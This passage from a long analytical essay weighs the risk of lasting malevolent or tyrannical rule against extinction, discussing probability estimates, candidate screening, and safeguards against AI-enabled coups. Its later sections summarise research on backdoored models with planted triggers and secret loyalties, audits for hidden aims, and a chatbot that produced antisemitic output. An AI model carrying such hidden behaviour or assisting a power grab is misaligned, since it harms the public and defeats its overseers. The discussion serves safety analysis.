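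On the strictest suffering-focused view, only suffering counts. Even a mostly happy future then has negative value, and extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. The scale from 0 to 1 no longer works, so futures have to be compared by how much suffering they contain. Malevolent control is an obvious candidate for the largest source of suffering, but so is incidental harm to animals or digital minds, and Baumann did not rank one above the other.

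Althaus says his worries about cruel regimes holding part of the universe matter much more on a view focused on s-risks than on an "upside-focused" view, which gives most weight to achieving very good futures. Better forecasts of dictatorship would not resolve this disagreement about values.

### Views that give future people little weight

Many people don't think it would be a great moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters even if only the present generation counts. They also think a policy based on the value of the far future would be undemocratic, since it could require extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk.

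Their calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of a maximum of 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is about five-ninths of that figure. After allowing for other causes of death, they put this chance at 1 per cent, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. One weakness is that an existential catastrophe from AI could leave most people alive but powerless, so some of the 10 per cent may not involve billions of deaths.

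They do not include tyranny, but a similar method can. If a dictatorship killed a tenth of living people and halved the value of everyone else's remaining life, it would destroy 55 per cent of the value that extinction would, so v would be 0.45. With the earlier probabilities, extinction would be about eighteen times as important. It is hard to get a very negative v when only living people count, because the worst scenarios involve victims who do not yet exist and rulers who last for thousands of years.

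The ranking changes for someone who thinks that future misery counts but that creating happy people has no value. On that view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, while a lasting tyranny harms every generation born under it. People who deny any duty to create future generations can therefore still disagree strongly about how bad permanent tyranny would be.

### Published probabilities

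The best-documented estimates of lasting tyranny come from Caplan in 2008 and from Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours announced the profile in August 2024 in *Why Orwell would hate AI*. Althaus gave a looser estimate in response. Davidson gave one for an AI-enabled coup in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (*46*).

Shulman and Thornley collect figures for extinction and similar catastrophes from Ord; Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI; a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers; and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of attendees at a conference on global catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives another from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

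| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Starts within 1,000 years | 5% | Personal judgement |
| Clare, 2024 | Regime gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | About a century | 0.3% | Three guesses multiplied |
| Althaus, 2024 or later | Totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial part of the universe and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely | Not given | Perhaps over 1% | Personal judgement |
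| Davidson, 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not given | 10% | Rough guess at several steps |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | By 2100 | 2% | Median survey answer |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% | 50% chance of human-level AI × 20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 100 years | 3% | Personal judgement |
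| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% | Personal judgement |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2070 | Over 10% | Personal judgement, with a 65% chance that such AI is feasible |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Not given | 5% | Median survey answer |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | AI "doom" | Not given | 10–20% | Personal judgement |

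Only Sandberg and Bostrom's figure is about extinction alone. The others include, or may include, futures in which people survive, so treating them as estimates of extinction makes it look more likely than their authors claimed. None of the tyranny estimates is specific to malevolent control either, since a totalitarian ruler might be a sincere and fairly mild believer.

Caplan's figure looks much higher than Clare's mainly because it covers a longer period. If the risk were constant, 5 per cent over a thousand years would be about 0.5 per cent per century, close to Clare's 0.3 per cent. The government in Caplan's estimate also has to last only a thousand years, while Clare had in mind rule that might never end.

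Clare multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will attempt it and a 5 per cent chance of success. 80,000 Hours is very unsure about all three. Raising them to 50, 50 and 20 per cent would give 5 per cent, while lowering them to 10, 10 and 1 per cent would give 0.01 per cent. The 80,000 Hours profile gives a result of about 1 in 330, but Althaus quoted it as 1 in 30,000. Multiplying Clare's three numbers gives 1 in 320, so Althaus's figure may come from an earlier version of the profile or from a mistake.

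The 5 per cent chance of success is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. Althaus doubts that it would resist consistently, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. He puts autocracies' share of world output at perhaps 20 to 25 per cent, and says a naive extrapolation would give a coalition of them the same share of the future. He accepts that many people might live fairly well under such regimes.

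If a regime controls only part of the future, the loss shrinks in proportion. A 1 per cent chance that a regime with v = −10 controls 5 per cent of the future gives an expected loss of 0.0055, about a twentieth of the loss from extinction in the illustration. Davidson observed that a strict longtermist would worry less about a coup in a weak country, because that country might gain little of the resources in space. But he added that its dictator might make a deal with stronger countries and stay in power permanently.

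Davidson's own 10 per cent, which he called "very made up", is the chance of someone seizing the United States, not of ruling the world forever. He thought a few of the necessary steps were fairly likely, but put perhaps two others at around 40 per cent each, which together give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup. If 13 per cent of coup leaders were malevolent, as in the more pessimistic of the earlier personality calculations, and a quarter of their coups led to lasting control, Davidson's 10 per cent would imply about a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting malevolent control. This agrees with Clare's estimate, but the agreement is little evidence for either figure because the quarter is invented.

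Caplan also gave conditional estimates, which are more useful for choosing between policies. He put the probability of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower his overall estimate to 3 per cent if parents remained free to choose, but raise it to 10 per cent under extensive government regulation.

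If the difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent were entirely due to world government, creating one would reduce value by about 17 percentage points at v = 0.3, and by 25 at v = 0. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce extinction risk by at least as much. However, worlds in which countries merge may differ in many other ways from worlds in which they do not, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the merger.

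### Invented probabilities

The most obvious objection is that all these numbers are guesses. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", which applies to his own figure too. Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers to an earlier survey about AI by an implausible amount. They also call estimates of AI risk the most speculative of those they use, yet AI has the largest estimate in Ord's list.

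Anyone who funds work on pandemics instead of tyranny has already judged that it will do more good, even if they refuse to give a number. It is therefore useful to ask how likely malevolent control would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and v = −1, malevolent control is the larger problem only if its chance is above 5 per cent. The estimates of lasting tyranny for this century are well below that, so extinction comes first on scale even if those estimates are five times too low.

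At v = −10, the threshold is about 0.9 per cent. Clare's estimate is below it and Althaus's may be above it, so the calculation cannot settle the ranking, which depends on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. People who disagree about the ranking may share the same values and differ only by a fraction of a percentage point in their estimates.

### Dominance by extreme values

A small chance of an extraordinarily bad future can dominate the calculation. If v has a 99 per cent chance of being 0 and a 1 per cent chance of being −1,000, its average is −10, and malevolent control overtakes extinction in the table. If the worst case is −10,000 instead, the average becomes −100. There is hardly any evidence for choosing between these values, since no society has had the technology to produce either outcome.

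One response is to cap v or ignore outcomes below a certain probability. Both rules stop unlikely, extreme outcomes from dominating the expected value, but both are arbitrary. Appealing to attitudes to risk does not clearly help either. People who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes will give this scenario more weight, but those who especially want their own work to make a difference will give it less, because that work will probably prevent nothing.

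The value v is measured relative to a good future, and a technology that could create vast numbers of suffering minds could also create vast numbers of happy ones. If the best futures were as good as the worst were bad, v would be −1, however many minds there were. Defending a value of −10 requires arguing that suffering counts for more than happiness, that it can be more intense, or that tyrannies would be larger or last longer than good societies. Each of these claims is debatable. But if the good futures people expect fall well short of the best possible, v could still be far below −1 under a ruler who maximised suffering.

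### Cluelessness about distant effects

Some critics doubt that anyone can predict how present actions will affect the world in a million years. Removing a cruel ruler might prevent a permanent tyranny, or it might start a civil war that a worse ruler wins. If the two effects are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, however much is at stake.

MacAskill replies that forecasters may be able to predict some lasting effects without tracing them through history. If an event this century locks in a regime, they only have to predict what happens up to the lock-in. Predicting politics thirty years ahead is difficult, but far easier than predicting it a million years ahead. The reply depends on lock-in being possible.

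Althaus and Baumann reply that preventing malevolent people from rising to power is valuable on almost all moral views. But people who share that aim can still disagree about a policy if they assign different values, v, to malevolent control. For example, a treaty that kept any government from gaining decisive influence might cut the chance of malevolent control by 0.1 percentage points but raise the chance of extinction by 0.15 points by making it harder to stop dangerous research. The treaty would be harmful at v = 0 and beneficial at v = −1.

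### Thorstad's criticisms of longtermist estimates

In *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert interview David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who previously worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and is one of the best-known critics of longtermist calculations. He admires effective altruists' work on poverty and global health, but thinks existential risk is not very high and projects to reduce it are not particularly effective. He criticises the kind of argument Hilary Greaves and MacAskill made in 2021, when they calculated that cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save more lives in expectation than the best short-term charities.

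One of Thorstad's objections is that longtermists ignore background risk. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive nine more. Eliminating the risk for this century alone raises that to ten. The gain is one century for any constant level of risk, because the danger returns in the next century. For the gain to be astronomical, the risk has to fall after this century and stay low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell from 10 per cent this century to 0.01 per cent in every later one, eliminating this century's risk would gain a thousand centuries.

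He also accuses longtermists of confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for a million years, humanity needs an average risk below about 0.14 per cent per century. A small improvement in the chance of surviving that long therefore requires low risk for ten thousand centuries, which a project that reduces risk only in this century cannot achieve by itself.

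A third objection is that longtermists sometimes estimate the number of future people from how many the universe could support, which gives far larger numbers than ordinary demographic projections. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for the more speculative ideas, such as surrounding stars with machinery to run digital minds.

These objections to the case for preventing extinction also affect the case for preventing malevolent control. If the future is short and thinly populated, fewer people would suffer under a tyranny or benefit from a good society, so preventing either catastrophe is worth less, though v may stay the same. Thorstad's arguments could then favour malaria prevention over preventing either catastrophe, without changing how those two priorities rank against each other.

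The value of v depends on how likely the tyranny is to last. Suppose a good society is worth 1 per century and a tyranny −1, and both face a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century. If the tyranny can never fall, v is −1. If it has a 10 per cent chance of falling at the end of each century that humanity survives, and a good society follows, v rises to about −0.05. A regime that lasted for centuries would be a disaster for everyone under it, but in the model it would be only slightly worse than extinction, and extinction would usually rank as the greater risk because it is much more probable.

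A longtermist can argue that advanced technology may make civilisation safe from extinction and regimes safe from revolt. This argument supports concern about both risks, but it relies on stability that nobody has observed. There is little reason to expect such stability from good societies but not from tyrannies, so somebody who doubts that tyrannies could be this stable should also doubt the vast, safe future that makes extinction seem so bad.

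Thorstad thinks effective altruists were right to warn about pandemics before COVID-19, and he does not claim that all longtermist projects are useless. But he distinguishes between showing that a project does good and showing that it does the most good. The same distinction applies to work on preventing malevolent rule. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people without lasting forever, so preventing another would be worth a great deal even if Thorstad is right about the far future. Whether to prefer that work to preventing pandemics would then depend on how many living people each could save.

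## Interventions: whether the risk can be reduced

Work on malevolent rule is worthwhile only if it can make such rule less likely or less harmful. Some proposals are meant to keep malevolent people out of power, others to limit what anyone in power can do, and a few concern the AI systems that would carry out a ruler's orders. Nobody has tested any of them against the kind of lasting control that worries longtermists, so the evidence comes from smaller problems such as hiring, ordinary politics and today's language models.

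### Screening candidates for power

Screening means measuring malevolent traits in people who want a powerful position and using the result to help decide who gets it. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, an online post from about four years after Althaus and Baumann's essay, suggests testing politicians, civil servants and the staff of AI companies. A party could test people before letting them stand for election and again before making them ministers. A high score could mean automatic rejection or be one piece of information among several. The post argues that screening is most promising at the earliest stages, because it is easier to turn down a candidate than to sack an incumbent.

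People already accept intrusive checks for sensitive jobs. Althaus and Baumann point out that investigators vetting someone for top-secret security clearance interview the person's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and read their psychiatric records. American agencies also use polygraphs extensively, although one estimate puts their accuracy at 77 to 95 per cent. The precedent is therefore mixed, since it suggests that institutions may be just as willing to adopt a poor test as a good one.

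Most existing measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, which a candidate can fake. Meta-analyses cited in *Myths and realities*, a paper on self-report assessments, found that people can exaggerate their good qualities when told to and can under-report signs of psychopathology. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* reports that faking also pushes scores for desirable traits towards the top of the scale. If honest candidates average 4.5 out of 5 for compassion and a callous one claims a 5, the scale has no room to separate them.

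*Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, a paper on detecting faking, notes that faking often changes the order in which people rank. The most callous candidate would still come last if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but a skilled manipulator is likely to be better at faking than most.

Research on offenders is less clear. In *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, half of the participants who scored below the cut-off for psychopathy had answered in a highly socially desirable way, compared with 12 per cent of those above it. Many low scorers may have been hiding psychopathic traits, or people with those traits may hold less respectable views and admit to them. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* cites a review of 19 studies in which socially desirable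 answering did not make self-reports less effective in forensic settings. However, a convicted prisoner has less of a reputation to protect than a presidential candidate. Questionnaires are therefore useful for anonymous research but are not a reliable way to screen out a clever candidate.

### Measures that are harder to fake

Former colleagues have seen how a candidate behaves, so their ratings of him are harder to manipulate than his ratings of himself. The earlier study of managers suggests asking subordinates in particular. But a malevolent person may have charmed his former colleagues, and he can bribe or frighten those who know what he is like.

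Some bodily responses are difficult to control. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, can detect a reaction within milliseconds of someone seeing a picture, and pupil size also changes quickly. One commenter on *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* mentions research that used children's weak pupil responses to unpleasant images at ages four to seven to predict later conduct problems. Many effects in this field are small, so the commenter suggests combining several measures whose errors are unrelated.

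Developing such a test requires examples of malevolent people, and the easiest to find have a diagnosis or a criminal record. Althaus and Baumann warn that a test based on them may miss self-controlled people who have avoided both. Another option is to test behaviour covertly, as some police forces do by staging situations to see whether an officer acts honestly, but this is expensive and measures honesty rather than cruelty.

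A psychologist in the same discussion, who had written his doctoral thesis on the problem, was much more pessimistic. In his experience, measures that are hard to fake are also much noisier, so fakeable ones often predict an individual's behaviour better despite their bias. He also said the subject is not neglected, because reducing false answers is a mainstream topic in psychology. The commenter who had listed the bodily measures replied that those measures are still neglected, and that an expensive test could be worthwhile for a small number of very powerful posts. The people Althaus and Baumann suggest testing include anyone whose feedback trains transformative AI and the first people to have their minds copied onto computers, if that ever becomes possible. No validated, manipulation-proof test of malevolence currently exists.

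### What an imperfect test would do

Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates have a dangerous level of some trait. A test flags 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 candidates, 50 have the trait and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have it, so

chance that a flagged person has the trait = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

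Seven in ten of the people it flags are innocent. The next table varies the assumptions:

| Test and candidates | Flagged per 1,000 | Flagged people who have the trait | People who pass but have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% have the trait | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors, and a candidate must fail both | 42 | 77% | 1.9% |
| One test, 1.2% have the trait | 108 | 9% | 0.3% |
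| One test, 5% have the trait, and half of those it would catch learn to beat it | 115 | 17% | 3.4% |

Whether to act on a 30 per cent chance that someone is dangerous depends on the decision. A company with fifty good applicants for one post can reject everyone the test flags, which cuts the share of dangerous people in the pool from 5 to 1.2 per cent. Removing an elected leader on the same evidence would usually be unjust, and much of the country would refuse to believe the result.

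*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* argues that noisy screening is probably better than none. That is true only if the test flags a larger share of malevolent people than of others. If malevolent people learned to fake so well that the test flagged only 5 per cent of them but 10 per cent of everyone else, they would be slightly more common among those who passed than among the original candidates, and passing would make them look more trustworthy.

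### Misuse, discrimination and voters

A government could misuse a test for psychopathy by declaring its opponents psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists similarly diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. A more convincing test would make such accusations more damaging, because the public would have more reason to trust a fabricated result.

Screening also judges people by traits they did not choose rather than by their actions. Someone with little natural empathy may have behaved decently all his life, and firing him over a brain scan would punish him for a trait he had never acted on. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. They acknowledge the ethical concerns, including that testing for malevolence could make personality testing widespread.

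They think a trusted test for malevolence would help mainly by creating common knowledge. Many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao of malevolence before it was too late, but anyone who spoke up could be dismissed as a slanderer or risked reprisals. An objective result might have let the doubters act together. But a test would only help in a country where parties and voters care about the result, and some voters like ruthless leaders. Someone must also be able to make the candidate take the test, which is unlikely during a revolution or coup.

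### Elections, courts and polarisation

Constitutional checks can work without anyone identifying the malevolent person. If an order needs approval from a president, a legislature and a court, and each independently has a 13 per cent chance of approving an atrocity, all three will approve it about 0.2 per cent of the time. Elections also let voters remove a bad leader without a war. The protection shrinks quickly once the president chooses the judges and legislators owe him their seats.

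The best evidence that checks on leaders' power work is indirect. Jones and Olken found that a leader's chance death affected economic growth in autocracies but had no detectable effect in democracies. Democracies also account for a small share of deaths from mass violence since 1800. This also suggests that checks work, but it is only a correlation, and democracies tend to be richer and more stable too. Moreover, the worst regimes abolished their checks before most of the killing began. In March 1933, for example, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it.

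Checks therefore need people who will defend them, which is the main argument for reducing polarisation. Voters who see the other party as an enemy will forgive almost anything in their own leader. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Weimar Germany, where the Nazi and Communist share of the vote rose from 13 per cent in 1928 to 56 per cent in 1933 as each party used the other's violence to justify its own. The essay takes up the political scientist Lee Drutman's proposal of proportional representation for the United States, because a party that needs coalition partners can't treat every other party as evil. But Weimar Germany already had proportional representation, which wasn't enough to prevent this polarisation, and critics have long blamed it for helping small extremist parties into parliament.

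Another approach is to change how leaders are selected. Althaus and Baumann observe that officials chosen by lot would be, on average, as malevolent as the general population, which is an improvement if open competition favours the ruthless. They also suggest increasing the number of women in power, since high levels of dark traits are significantly more common among men. A lottery would give up any benefit from choosing people for their competence, and with either measure we would still know little about the particular person who ends up in charge.

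The usual objection to this work is that the field is crowded. Much of political science is about keeping power out of the wrong hands, and Althaus and Baumann suspect that people have already identified and implemented many of the promising measures. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concedes that none of its political proposals does exceptionally well on scale, tractability and neglectedness combined, but argues that so much money goes into this area that spending it slightly better could still be valuable. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, political institutions will be roughly the same as they are now, so their current condition matters more, but there will be little time for constitutional reform.

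### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Work on AI-enabled coups is newer, and Davidson calls the risk "much more neglected" than AI takeover. The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the protection that human soldiers and officials used to provide by refusing orders. Forethought recommends that the written rules governing a model's behaviour forbid it to help with a coup, and that developers publish those rules. For this to work, the rules have to take priority over requests from company executives and government officials. Forethought also recommends checking models for secret loyalties and giving more people access to powerful systems, so that no small group has a monopoly.

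Some of this had been put into practice by late 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. But this is Anthropic's own policy, which it can change, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

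Plotters inside a company would look for a version without such rules. Developers sometimes make "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with any request, for testing and internal work. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that companies could instead train internal models that can still refuse, make unrestricted versions only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards.

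Experiments with other hidden behaviour provide some evidence about secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a certain cue, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Audits can therefore work, at least when the auditors have good access and the person who planted the aim isn't trying to obstruct them.

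Another proposal is to build AI systems that obey the law, since coups are illegal by definition. This would stop a general who sends tanks to parliament, but it would do less against a leader who changes the law first, as Hitler did in 1933, unless the systems also followed some principle that a legislature could not repeal.

Safeguards can also become a means of taking power. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* described, without endorsing, a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to the danger by putting their allies in charge of AI companies. A would-be dictator would want to control both what counts as a coup and who audits the models. Dividing these decisions between several bodies makes them harder to capture, as separating powers does in a government.

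### Model weights and computing power

A rule against helping with coups is of little use if a thief can copy the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, and train the rule out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND to argue that AI companies are not prepared for attacks by the most capable states. It also notes that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the project's strict security. Better security would help against foreign dictators and thieves, but not against a president or chief executive who already has lawful access.

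Controls on computing power intervene earlier, by limiting who can train or run advanced AI systems at all. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the limits also apply to other countries. Further proposals include chips that can report their location and a ban on building the largest data centres in autocracies, where a government could seize them.

The essay compares chips to uranium, because export controls and monitoring slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and only nine states have them. One of the nine is North Korea, the clearest surviving example of totalitarian rule, so the comparison is better evidence that controls can delay such a regime's access to a technology than that they can prevent it. Export controls may also worsen relations with China and encourage it to build its own chip industry.

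A more basic problem is that controls on computing power reduce the number of people who could misuse it but give more power to those who remain. If the only two or three groups with advanced AI are in democracies, and one of those democracies then elects a malevolent leader, nobody outside will be able to resist him. Forethought recommends the opposite approach, sharing access more widely. Democracies can partly combine the two by keeping hardware out of autocracies while spreading control over it among their own companies, courts and legislatures.

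### Training AI systems against spite and cruelty

If malevolent tendencies can appear in AI systems, developers can try to train against them. Althaus and Baumann proposed designing training environments that reward cooperation, so that spite never becomes useful. Later proposals include giving a model written principles, adding invented examples of compassionate behaviour to its initial training text, and testing it for cruelty or punitiveness before release. Removing books like *Mein Kampf* from the training text is less promising, because such filtering hasn't worked well even for narrow subjects and a model needs to understand hatred to argue against it.

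Giving AI systems a decent character could help even if alignment failed. A system that escaped human control but disliked suffering would be much less dangerous than one that enjoyed it. A system under human control could still refuse to torture prisoners, or try to dissuade its user. Conversations with GPT-4 have produced lasting reductions in people's belief in conspiracy theories, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites as grounds for some optimism. However, the participants had volunteered for a study, and a dictator can replace an AI adviser that annoys him.

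The evidence on whether such training lasts is mixed. Lulla and colleagues lowered models' scores on dark traits by training them on benign answers, but tested them mainly with questionnaires. Emergent misalignment shows that further training can easily undo a developer's work, and can sometimes repair it. Hubinger's result is more worrying because it shows that a bad habit can survive training designed to remove it. There is little public evidence on the most important question, which is whether a kind character survives long training on automatically scored tasks, the sort of training Davidson worried about.

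A model's character also depends on its developer. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, posted extreme antisemitic and racist messages and called itself "MechaHitler". If one company trains its models to be humane, a malevolent customer can use another company's, and a malevolent owner can train its models differently. Independent tests would let regulators keep the worst models off the market, but they wouldn't stop a ruler who controls the regulator.

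### Genetic selection

The most controversial proposal in Althaus and Baumann's essay is that, if genetic enhancement happens anyway, parents and clinics should select embryos against malevolent traits, especially when the child is likely to be extraordinarily intelligent. They did not advocate enhancement itself. A clinic might, for example, avoid implanting embryos whose genetic scores for dark tetrad traits are above the 99th percentile. Genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the differences in adult personality, and they wanted researchers to find the relevant variants before the technology arrives.

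They strongly warned that people have committed atrocities in the name of breeding better humans, and that a government might select against rebelliousness by calling it antisocial, which would make totalitarian rule easier to sustain. They also noted that some narcissism may be useful in a politician or entrepreneur. They concluded that campaigning publicly for the idea would be premature.

Genetic scores also predict personality poorly, and Althaus and Baumann themselves expect embryo selection to be difficult. If a score had a correlation of 0.1 with malevolence, rejecting the 1 per cent of embryos with the highest scores would remove only about 2 per cent of the people who would have ended up in the top 1 per cent for malevolence. Children born after such screening would take decades to reach high office, too long to affect who controls AI in the next ten or twenty years. The policy would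 also discard embryos, and stigmatise living people with similar genes, because of conduct most of them would never engage in.

### How much each proposal depends on malevolence

Screening and genetic selection help only to the extent that malevolent people are the problem. Constitutional checks, coup safeguards and security for model weights also restrain rulers who are reckless, fanatical or mistaken. Training an AI system to dislike cruelty is more specific to malevolence than training it to refuse unlawful orders, but it also addresses the risk that the AI itself is malevolent.

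Suppose, with invented numbers, that malevolent people would make 30 out of every 100 serious attempts to gain lasting control, and reckless or mistaken people the other 70. A check that blocks half of all attempts stops 50. Screening that catches 80 per cent of malevolent people stops 24. If a malevolent ruler would do s times as much harm as a reckless one, then

harm prevented by screening = 0.8 × 30 × s = 24s

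harm prevented by the check = 0.5 × (30 × s + 70) = 15s + 35

Screening prevents more harm than the check once s is above about 3.9. Anyone who thinks a sadist's rule would be far worse than a fool's therefore has a reason to care about personality, even though most of the danger comes from people who are not malevolent. But this depends on the test working. If candidates learn to beat it and it catches only 40 per cent of malevolent people, screening prevents 12s, which is less than the check prevents however large s is.

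Unlike accurate screening, checks on power also obstruct good rulers. A legislature that can block a tyrant can also block a leader who is trying to shut down a dangerous AI project, and an AI system that refuses to help concentrate power may refuse in an emergency when helping would have saved lives.

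## Practice: how organisations rank and fund the problem

Organisations that advise people on careers or pay for research have to choose which of these risks to prioritise, however poor the estimates are. Their choices show how much weight they give malevolence, but are weak evidence of how large the risk is. 80,000 Hours publishes the best-documented ranking, which uses the three-factor framework and so ranks problems higher for being neglected and tractable as well as large.

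### From "potential highest priority" to "sometimes recommended"

In June 2020, less than two months after Althaus and Baumann posted their essay, 80,000 Hours included malevolent actors among 17 "potential highest priorities", issues that might turn out to be as pressing as its main ones. It had asked six of its advisers for suggestions and added its own ideas, and it leaned towards including any issue that two people suggested. It had not investigated any of the 17 enough to know whether they deserved the label. The others included voting reform and atomic-scale manufacturing, and three of them (stable totalitarianism, s-risks and threats to liberal democracy) overlapped with malevolence.

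The EA Forum's topic page still quoted this rating in 2022, but by May 2026 80,000 Hours rated work on malevolent actors "Sometimes recommended". It said this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems.

This apparent demotion is weak evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours studied malevolence again and thought less of it. Both ratings mean much the same thing, that the problem might be very important and that nobody has looked at it closely. 80,000 Hours marks the 2026 profile "exploratory", but the text repeats most of the 2020 entry almost word for word. One of the few differences is that Mao no longer appears beside Hitler and Stalin as a leader who plausibly had strong dark traits. In both versions, 80,000 Hours says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others.

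A change of strategy may explain the lack of a new investigation. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on the transition to a world with AGI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI. Research on politicians' personalities mostly falls outside that scope.

### How power concentration took over the subject

Less than a year after announcing Clare's profile of stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours replaced that problem with AI-enabled power grabs, which it placed near the top of its ranking (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It wanted to concentrate on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent, which involved AI, and to include small groups that gained dangerous amounts of control without creating a totalitarian state in the traditional sense. It also suggested that power grabs might deserve extra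 workers more than AI takeover did, since so few people were working on them.

By autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours listed seven core problems: loss of control of AI systems, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. S-risks were one of six "emerging priorities". Malevolent actors were in neither group. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had a separate topic heading for them with 13 items, but it had removed that heading by autumn 2026.

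The ruler's motive became less central each time the problem was renamed. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* described only routes in which somebody deliberately takes or entrenches power. Its replacement, *Extreme power concentration*, adds two routes that need no coup. In one, a company or country becomes so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. In the other, most people can no longer understand what is happening or organise against it, partly because they depend on AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them.

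The newer 80,000 Hours profile still treats malevolence as one of two reasons to expect tyranny, since people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits and may actively want to cause harm. The other reason is that power corrupts. But 80,000 Hours would worry about concentrated power even under a benevolent dictator, because most people would lose their say in politics, fewer ways of life would survive, and a handful of people might permanently impose their moral blind spots. It also puts a fair amount of weight on the intuition that nobody should hand the future to a few people, and calls its more specific arguments brittle.

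Power concentration covers the most discussed scenario, in which a cruel person uses AI to take control, and its proposed remedies would work against such a person. They include the usual safeguards against coups, protection for whistleblowers, and contracts that stop any one party from gaining too much influence over advanced AI. None of them involves assessing the character of the people in charge. Of the other parts of the original concern, terrorists who want to kill everyone now come under engineered pandemics and catastrophic AI misuse, and malicious AI systems partly come under loss of control. Research on measuring dark traits, which Althaus and Baumann wanted most, does not clearly fit anywhere on the list.

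Under the new framing, organisations can overlook progress in reducing malevolence. Suppose that extreme power concentration has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that 13 per cent of the people who end up in control are malevolent, so the chance of malevolent control is 1.3 per cent. Halving either figure would reduce this to 0.65 per cent. But halving the malevolent share would leave the chance of power concentration at 10 per cent, so an organisation that tracked only that chance would record no progress. The framing can also obscure a trade-off. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Anyone worried mainly about malevolence would want to know which kind of power grab was more likely to attract cruel people.

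### Organisations and their premises

No organisation in this field works mainly on malevolent rulers. Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering each cover part of the subject, for different reasons.

Forethought is an Oxford research group that MacAskill established to study how AI will affect society. Its premise is that AI may soon cause very rapid change, and that decisions made during that period could last. Davidson's work on coups follows from this view, which implies that a coup matters even if its leader is not cruel.

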